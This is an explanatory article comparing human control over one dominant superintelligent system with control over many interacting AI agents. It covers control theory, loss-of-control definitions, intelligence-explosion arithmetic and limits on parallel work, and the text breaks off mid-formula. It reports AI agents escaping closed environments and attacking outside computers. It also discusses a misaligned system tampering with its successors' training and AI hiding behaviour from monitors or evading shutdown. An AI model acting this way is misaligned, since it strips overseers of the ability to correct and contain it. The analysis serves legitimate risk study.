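# Human control over superintelligent AI: one dominant system compared with many interacting agents

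## What control, superintelligence and takeoff mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or collective of AI systems, that outperforms humans, including large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. No publicly known system qualifies, but several companies aim to build one, and people may be unable to direct or stop something far more capable than themselves. People often picture a superintelligence as a single machine that pulls ahead of everything else. Superhuman ability might instead appear first in a large population of agents, none of which is superhuman alone. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a web browser, and companies already run them, often many at a time. Whether people could keep control may depend on which of these happens, and comparing them requires terms that writers on the subject tend to use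 loosely.

### Two yardsticks for superintelligence

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not count because it is superhuman in only one domain. The definition does not specify how many humans the system is being compared with. A system could beat every individual at every task and still accomplish less than a company with 50,000 employees.

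Bostrom's scheme includes groups of minds as well as single ones, although the word "intellect" suggests one mind. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of an online reading group on his book, summarises the three forms he described. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. It is strongest on tasks with parts that members can work on in parallel. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the other two, so they differ in what each can do at first. The reading group's host was not sure that the collective form belongs on the list, since organising many minds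 looks like a way of becoming faster or better, with added communication overhead.

More recently, researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators have defined superintelligence by comparison with organisations rather than individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 10,000 experts, that means beating 100,000 person-years of work within about a year.

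The imagined experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise rise as technology improves. Without a cut-off date, the experts could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which an ASI working alone would do as well as the same ASI working with a large group of humans. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to direct the system towards outputs that people find worthwhile.

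Genewein and colleagues define ASI by its results, regardless of how many parts produce them, so a collective can qualify. They write that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances, or running copies of a model. They set the bar high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. The comparison is with an entire human research field, so there is little reason to require the AI to be one mind. A population of agents, each no better than a skilled professional, would therefore qualify if its joint work beat that of the research field. Whether any such population could work together well enough is a separate, empirical question.

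### How fast, and led by how many

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6* introduces Bostrom's chapter on how fast this might happen. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

The speed of a takeoff does not determine how many systems lead it. In a single-system takeoff, one AI system, or one developer's system, pulls decisively ahead of all others. In a multi-agent takeoff, superhuman capability comes from many interacting agents, whoever owns them. People often conflate speed with number because a faster takeoff makes a head start more valuable. If two developers are six months apart, the first has a superintelligence long before the second begins in a takeoff that lasts a week, but the two advance almost side by side in one that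 lasts twenty years. Fast takeoffs therefore tend to favor a single system, though several developers could reach the threshold of a fast takeoff in the same week, and in a slow one a single company could spend years buying its rivals or cornering the supply of chips. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could shorten both single-system and multi-agent takeoffs.

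*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world with one such agency is called unipolar, and a world where several opposing agencies each hold significant power is called multipolar.

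Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent computer. He allowed that even a shared moral code could count if its followers enforced it well enough. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does.

A single-system takeoff would produce a singleton only if the leader also used its advantage to keep others from catching up, the route Bostrom described for an agency with a decisive technological lead. A multi-agent takeoff could also end in a singleton, for instance if the agents converged on the same goals or one institution came to govern them all. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He saw benefits in one, such as preventing arms races, but warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes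 bad with it. The existence of a singleton would not determine whether humans are in control, because the agency at the top could be a human government with a superintelligence at its command.

### One process, one fleet, many owners

The distinction between "one system" and "many agents" is too coarse for questions about oversight, because the most realistic arrangement today has features of both. Three cases need to be distinguished.

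The simplest case is a *single process*, in which one copy of one model does one thing at a time. An overseer has one stream of actions to follow.

In a *single-owner fleet*, one owner runs thousands of instances of the same model. All the instances share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to its input.

A *many-owner population* consists of different models that companies, governments and individuals run for their own purposes. The models interact when they trade, exchange messages or depend on the same infrastructure, and nobody has authority over all of them.

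Genewein and colleagues sketch two societies of superintelligences that roughly match the fleet and the population. One is a "super-collective" of a huge number of similar members that constantly share knowledge and cooperate closely. The other is a diverse mix of specialists and generalists that organise themselves through something like market competition. The match is imperfect because one owner can run several different models, and thousands of customers can rent copies of the same one.

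The fleet is hard to classify because it is one system by ownership but many by behaviour. A single party holds the weights, pays for the computers, and can retrain or withdraw every instance. If the question is whether one developer has pulled ahead of the rest, the fleet counts as one system, and its rise would be a single-system takeoff. But each instance has its own task and its own record of what has happened so far, so instances act differently despite having identical weights. Thousands of them act at the same time, one instance's output becomes another's input, and the overall result may be something that nobody assigned to any of them. Because the instances share weights, a flaw in one is probably present in all the others.

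People have long controlled outcomes without controlling every action that produces them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and pays bonuses for punctual delivery, but leaves them to decide how to drive. The company controls its deliveries even though it steers none of the trucks. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. The owner of a fleet of AI instances is in a similar position, with two differences. The instances can copy one another's memories and share what they have learned far faster than drivers can. And the shepherd understands the sheep much better than they understand the shepherd, but the owner would not have that advantage over a superintelligent fleet.

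### What it takes to be in control

Human control over an AI is the ability of people to set its goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Setting goals includes changing them later if the original ones turn out to be bad. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an operator may be able to stop a system but not see enough of what it does to know when to stop it, or may see a problem but have no way to intervene.

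Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whatever those goals are about. People could command an AI perfectly and still fail to get what they want from it, just as a farmer with a good harvest will go hungry if he cannot cook. They might also keep hold of what they care about without directly controlling every AI, or lose it through disruption alone, without any AI having taken control of anything. The four abilities are narrower. They concern the AI itself and are valuable largely as a means to control in the broader sense.

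The broader account adds a mechanism, a loop in which a controller senses the state of its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again, including the effects of its own intervention. Seeing what an AI does is the sensing step. Correcting it takes a decision and an intervention, and stopping it is the most drastic intervention. The loop can fail at any step. The sensors may lag behind events, the people in charge may be unable to decide, or the intervention may come at the wrong moment. Chin and colleagues add that if the controlled system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with each other and with the goals of the whole.

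Even an intact control loop can fail if the controller has too few responses. A controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances, provided that each disturbance calls for a different response. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this condition *requisite variety* in 1956. For example, suppose an office should stay within two degrees of 20°C. It needs cooling in a heatwave, heating in a frost, and neither on a mild day. A unit that can only heat or stay off has two responses for three kinds of weather, so the office will overheat in every heatwave, however accurate the thermometer is.

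Control depends on strength and speed as well as the number of possible responses. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a heater that is too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that fails because it takes only one reading a year. They also distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A powerful heater configured never to run at full power has the intrinsic variety but lacks the effective variety, which is what matters for control.

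The same distinction applies to people who oversee AI. An off switch gives them two responses, leaving the system running or stopping it. That may be enough for a system that drafts reports. If the system balances an electricity grid, stopping it may do so much damage that nobody will press the switch, and the overseers then have an intrinsic capacity but no effective one. Overseers may also have too many actions to review. If 1,000 instances each propose one risky action an hour, and a reviewer needs six minutes to judge each action, keeping up would take 100 reviewers working without a break, assuming they understand what they are approving.

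Overseers who have too few responses for what an AI might do can add more, by hiring reviewers or using other AI systems to help, or they can narrow what the AI may do. Narrowing can leave the AI unable to adapt, just as a driver with no discretion cannot find a way round a closed road. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which enforcing alignment on the parts of a system tends to reduce their ability to cope with surprises.

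According to a theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby, a good controller must also have a good model of whatever it regulates. The model has to capture only the features that matter for control, so a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without modelling the weather. Superintelligence makes this requirement look especially hard to meet, because people could hardly hope to predict in detail the reasoning of a system that outthinks whole research fields. One of the central uncertainties in the subject is how simple a model of such a system could be and still be good enough to control it.

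It also matters who is in control. A company might have firm control over its AI systems while the public, and even the company's own government, has none.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "loss of control" as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers a single process, a fleet or a population. It excludes cases where a dictator or a thief has firm control of a powerful AI, however bad that would be for everybody else. It also excludes an agent that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off, because the engineer can easily regain control.

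Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control even though no AI resists it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three disagreements. The first is about future capabilities, such as hiding behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and evading shutdown. The second is about propensity, meaning whether AI systems would use such abilities against their overseers, either because someone directs them to or because training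 has left them with unintended goals. The third is about deployment, meaning how critical the systems that an AI touches will be, what it will have access to and what it will be allowed to do.

On their account, control would be lost only if all three factors were present. A sceptic therefore needs to reject only one of them, and two sceptics can agree that the risk is small while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Someone who thinks the risk is high has to expect all three. That view requires more assumptions, but it is not necessarily less likely to be true, because competition between companies could push capability and deployment forward together.

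In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require, particularly in sustained work without supervision. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environments and attacked outside computers, so the February judgement is no longer a reliable guide to what current systems can do.

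## How the capability of one system grows

The faster an AI system's capability grows, the sooner it could acquire the abilities that loss of control requires. Three trends drive that growth today. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms reach a given result with about a third of the computation. Together, these trends increase developers' "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it) roughly tenfold a year. However, chips and data centres take years to build, and spending cannot grow at that rate for ever. Software can improve with much shorter delays, because a better AI system can start work on its successor's software almost as soon as it is built.

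### From Good's argument to an equation

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was describing recursive self-improvement. Some writers now use that term for any AI that helps with AI research, and others only for AI that does all of it.

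Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Even if a machine can improve its own design, each further improvement may be harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that the process could also stall for lack of an input that AI cannot supply.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays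 constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls and slower if it rises.

Recalcitrance has no unit of measurement, so recent models use quantities that researchers can estimate. One is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computation yields. Another is cumulative research effort, all the research done on the problem so far. The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient.

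In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and his co-authors, AI becomes the workforce for the research that improves it. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI labour in this model equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer with fixed hardware can therefore run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles.

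The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that AI does all the research. For efficiency to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the developer also has twice as many AI researchers as during the previous doubling, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1 they get longer. At exactly 1 they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The formula holds only if twice as many researchers do twice as much research in the same time, although real teams lose some of that to duplicated work.

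### Two paths from the same start

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. The times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the second takes 8.1 months and the third 10.9, and the total time grows without limit.

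| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | about 7 years | 6 months | about 3 weeks |
| Total time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | about 27 years | 5 years | about 26 months |

The formula also gives the size of a leader's advantage over a rival that follows the same path six months behind and copies nothing. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's, whatever *r* is. If *r* is 1.5, after 26 months the leader has completed ten doublings and the rival about five, and the leader's software is 29 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's advantage has narrowed to about 1.4 times by the same date.

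Infinitely many doublings in 29 months are impossible, and the people who build these models do not expect them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of computation and physics. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. The formula can therefore describe only part of the growth, though ten doublings would be enough to transform the problem of human control.

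Ord identifies a further limit, which smooth equations leave out. Improvement comes in rounds, in which one system helps to build the next, and Ord calls the time a round takes the generation time. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into 29 months. Each adds a finite improvement, so infinite growth in finite time is impossible, however large the improvements are. Generation time can be seconds when an AI rewrites the prompts and tools around a fixed model, but it is months when a developer trains a new model from scratch. Ord doubts that the fast rounds could go far without the slow ones.

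He therefore expects any explosion to have phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. It steepens as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then flattens as the software nears some ceiling. A developer could cause trouble even without the steepening phase. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

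The equation also leaves unclear what grows. Doubling software efficiency gives a developer more AI researchers, but not necessarily cleverer ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns to research on efficiency from the returns to research on capability, but most models combine the two in one number. Chan and colleagues combine them by assuming that a gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in headcount. They call this assumption questionable because mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many there are.

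This kind of single-system takeoff would therefore involve a very large fleet with a single owner. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current models do.

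### What could slow the loop

The best-documented friction is that ideas get harder to find. Each idea can be found only once, and AI researchers have already used some of the easy ones, such as deleting duplicate pages from training text. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. The parameter *r* already includes this friction, so the question is whether *r* is above or below 1 for AI.

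Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. All three are above the threshold of 1, but in two of the subfields the 90% range extends below it, in one case down to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and use the averages from the same work to calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does now. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of research by about 2.6, whereas standard growth models allow at most a factor of two. With the same *r* and a factor of exactly two, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 and stays there than on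 this factor.

The historical data cannot settle that. Developers were adding computing power rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from hardware, in which case *r* would be lower with hardware fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would make *r* higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. Economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting the effects of a hundredfold increase in the workforce.

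#### Compute and data

Even if *r* is above 1, AI researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. Twenty million AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

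How serious this problem is depends on how large experiments have to be. If they have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient software would not remove the problem, because it would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on this point as mixed.

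Training data is scarce in some fields and plentiful in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this shortage by having models attempt problems whose solutions a computer can check, and learn from those attempts. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change some code and measure whether training gets faster. Biology suits it less because experiments are slow and costly.

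An explosion could therefore be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its other abilities improve much more slowly. Such a system might not meet the definition of superintelligence, but it could be superhuman at skills that matter for control, such as finding flaws in software.

#### Slow steps and tasks that AI cannot do

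Some steps take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but by the tenth doubling in the example above, efficiency doubles every three weeks. Efficiency can double that quickly only if each training run brings several doublings at once, or if developers can improve an existing model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can achieve.

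Other steps may be hard to automate. Suppose that building a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the process that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computation. An observer could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion.

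Davidson and his co-authors found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if AI automated research on hardware as well as software. Their model also includes the wider economy. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. This loop relieves the shortage of compute, but it is slower than a software-only loop because it involves factories and power lines.

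### Why Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely

In July 2026 Ord argued that an intelligence explosion is credible but will probably not happen. His argument starts from the way AI research is now done, by organisations of thousands of people and AI systems in which AI has taken over programming and simple experiments first. Early writers on intelligence explosions instead imagined a program that rewrites its own source code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can intervene.

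He doubts that programming is what limits progress. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, recognise which conceptual problems matter and occasionally invent a new kind of architecture. He thinks AI has not shown that it can do these things. Even if it learned to do them all, progress might level off as the systems grew more complex or approached fundamental limits.

The central question is how much of AI progress comes from accumulating small, measurable improvements and how much from rare new ideas. If small improvements are enough, current methods could go a long way. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, which is evidence against Ord's view. It is also no longer clear that AI lacks judgement about research, since Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which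 research ideas would succeed. But choosing the best idea from a list is easier than coming up with it, and the same survey reports that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete.

Ord thinks the process could be dangerous even without an explosion. A temporary speed-up could still push capabilities ahead of safety research, widen the leader's advantage, and leave society without the chance to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. It could also let one misaligned AI corrupt all its successors.

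### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Chan and colleagues report that horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person several months.

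METR's tasks take a person at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. The strongest models had reached that limit by May 2026, so the tasks could no longer measure their progress just as the question of acceleration became urgent. Ord also compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that never made a mistake on routine computer work would have an infinite horizon but might still be unable to invent anything.

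Anthropic reports that its AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also estimates the share of its research and development that AI "leads", meaning that AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has equivalent data. The share also doesn't measure speed, because even if AI leads a quarter of the work, the next model may arrive no sooner if people still have to do the slowest part.

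Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop itself. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows;
- how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. If the product of these elasticities exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any more people or chips. Using an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI, they calculate that the product exceeds 1 when each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents came into use is about 9%.

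On those figures, the loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain an acceleration. The 9% is a rough estimate based on AI engineers' own reports of how much the tools help them, which people can misjudge. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been growing. The 60% figure is some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but little evidence that one won't begin in 2027.

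Better data might not give much warning either. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a research process can start to amplify its own improvements before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also occur without such amplification. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) raises the question of how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth when progress is partly random. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on returns nobody has observed yet. Near the threshold, a small error in estimating *r* can lead an observer to predict explosive growth from a process that will fade, or the reverse.

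### The time left to react

A single developer's system has an important advantage for human control, because the developer alone holds the weights and can test each new model before letting it work on the next one. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer can go back to the previous model or shut down the computers that run the research.

Outsiders have less information because companies use their newest systems internally first. A government might not learn that AI had taken over a company's research until well after it happened. Chan and colleagues also expect the developer's staff to lose expertise as they do less of the research. A misaligned system could tamper with the training of its successors. Testing each model separately might then miss a flaw that every model inherits from the one before, particularly if AI also designs the tests.

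The time available for testing may shrink as well. If people need six weeks to examine a new model properly, the examination takes about a quarter of the first doubling in the example with *r* at 1.5. By the seventh doubling, which starts about 22 months in, it takes nearly the whole doubling. If research continues during the examination, the system under review is only about half as efficient as its replacement by the time the reviewers finish. With *r* at 0.7, the reviewers would have more time with each doubling.

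The developer can avoid this by making every new model wait for approval before it does any research. In Ord's terms, a mandatory six-week review keeps the generation time from falling below six weeks, which rules out the runaway case, although each round could still bring a large jump in capability. However, the same wait delays more progress as progress speeds up. With *r* at 1.5, the developer loses a quarter of a doubling in six weeks at the start, and nearly two doublings by the tenth doubling. A developer with a close rival would therefore be most tempted to skip the review when progress was fastest, which is also when the reviewers would most need the time.

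## How the capability of a population of agents grows

A developer that reviews every new model may still miss an increase in capability between reviews, because a population of agents can become more capable without any single agent changing. The population can also do more than any of its members, just as a university can offer degrees in forty subjects although no professor could teach more than a few. The owners of AI agents can increase the population's capability in three ways: by running more copies, giving the agents different jobs, or letting them trade with one another.

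### Copies, specialists and markets

The simplest way to make a population of agents more capable is to run more copies. An owner with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of a model as easily as one, and each has all the skill of the original. The copies can split a task into parts, or each can attempt the whole task so that the owner can pick the best result. Splitting works well for searching ten thousand documents but badly for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

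Division of labour makes use of differences between agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trend. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, then combines the results. The team can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. The specialists can be instances of the same model with different tools, instructions and surrounding software.

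Agents can combine their skills through a market without an orchestrator. An agent that lacks a skill pays another agent for it, and prices steer work towards agents that do it well or cheaply. Buyers do not need to know how sellers work or who owns them, so a market can connect agents with thousands of different owners. This makes it the natural route to greater capability for a population with many owners. It is also the route with the least evidence, because the controlled experiments mostly involve copies and specialists under a single owner.

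### AI services and the patchwork hypothesis

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent capability would more likely come from many AI services than from one all-purpose agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or checking a design, and other services can use its output. A large enough network of services might do almost anything people want done, although no single service would be generally intelligent.

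Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, the proposal that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. Today's agents have uneven skills. The same model can reason like a specialist about a hard problem and then make a mistake on an easy one. If the gaps differ from agent to agent, a network can send each task to an agent that handles it well, and the network may have no serious gaps.

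Tomašev and colleagues expect this for economic reasons. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and suppliers build specialised agents to meet that demand. Companies then need software to direct work among these agents. The network grows faster when agents are easier to connect, and shared communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make connecting them easier. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

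The premise that individual agents have large gaps in their abilities has quickly become weaker. In December 2025, Tomašev and his co-authors wrote that most models failed on software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, the strongest models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. As single models become more general, there is less time in which a network could be generally intelligent while none of its members is. The economic argument still holds, because a cheap specialist can undercut a general model that is able to do the same work. But cheap specialists may all come from the same few developers, in which case the network would have fewer independent parts than it appears to have.

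#### Why nobody might notice

A patchwork of agents, unlike a single developer's model, has no release date and nobody in charge of testing it. Its abilities also change whenever an agent joins, acquires a tool or discovers what another agent offers, so there may be no clear moment when it arrives.

Tomašev and his co-authors suggest that one sign of general intelligence in a network of agents would be that it routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. Another sign would be stable groups of agents that exchange a great deal of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores". They accept that the change may be continuous, in which case no test could identify the day it happened and observers would have to follow a trend.

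People may also be part of the patchwork, which blurs the boundary further. Tomašev and his co-authors would count a system as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow jobs such as a laboratory measurement. This differs from the familiar case of a company whose human managers use AI tools.

The network's capability could also grow suddenly if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that some agent in the network can do each step reliably, and that the project fails if any step goes to the wrong agent. An orchestrator that picks the right agent for a step 80% of the time completes about 11% of such projects (0.8¹⁰), while one that does so 95% of the time completes about 60%. Each agent would score the same as before when tested on its own, because no agent has improved.

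### The price of working in parallel

Economists describe the returns to adding workers with the parallelisability exponent λ (lambda), which they also call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If *N* equally able workers share a task, they finish it *N*^λ times as fast as one worker would. With λ at 1, ten workers are ten times as fast and nothing is lost. With λ below 1, they duplicate each other's work, wait for each other and spend time on messages. The total labour is the number of workers multiplied by the time they take. It therefore grows by a factor of

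*N* ÷ *N*^λ = *N*^(1−λ).

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He notes that economists find similar values for human teams.

| Agents | Speed, λ = 0.5 | Labour, λ = 0.5 | Speed, λ = 0.7 | Labour, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
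| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

Ten thousand agents would finish a year of one agent's work in 14 hours to just under four days, using between 16 and 100 years of agent labour. The extra labour would be wasteful for routine work but well justified for anyone racing to finish first.

The formula has no upper limit, and real tasks do. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, covers tasks in which some steps have to happen one after another. If *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence, the speed-up from *N* workers is

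1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*).

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including a five-day training run that can't be split. A hundred agents would need those five days and about one more, making them nearly 17 times as fast. Ten thousand agents would still need the five days, so they would be just under 20 times as fast, and adding more agents could not raise the speed-up above 20. Ten thousand agents could reach the hundredfold speed-up in the table only on a task in which less than 1% of the work is sequential. An exponent measured on small teams may therefore greatly overestimate the speed-up from large ones.

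Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a related objection to the standard growth models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In those models, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even with diminishing returns. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team with today's tools, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

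Trammell concludes that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at once. Raising it takes what he calls parallelisation technology, such as a simulator of the factory accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at the same time. AI agents alone may raise the limit considerably, since new instances start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this to bring one large jump, after which the limit's growth would again depend on how fast the tools improve.

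#### How many opinions a team really has

Duplicated work is one drawback of adding agents. Another is that agents that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other when they check each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this drawback in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more people pull with them.

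They start from a standard correction in statistics. If *N* agents answer a question and the average correlation between their answers is ρ (rho), the agents are worth only as much as

*N*_eff = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

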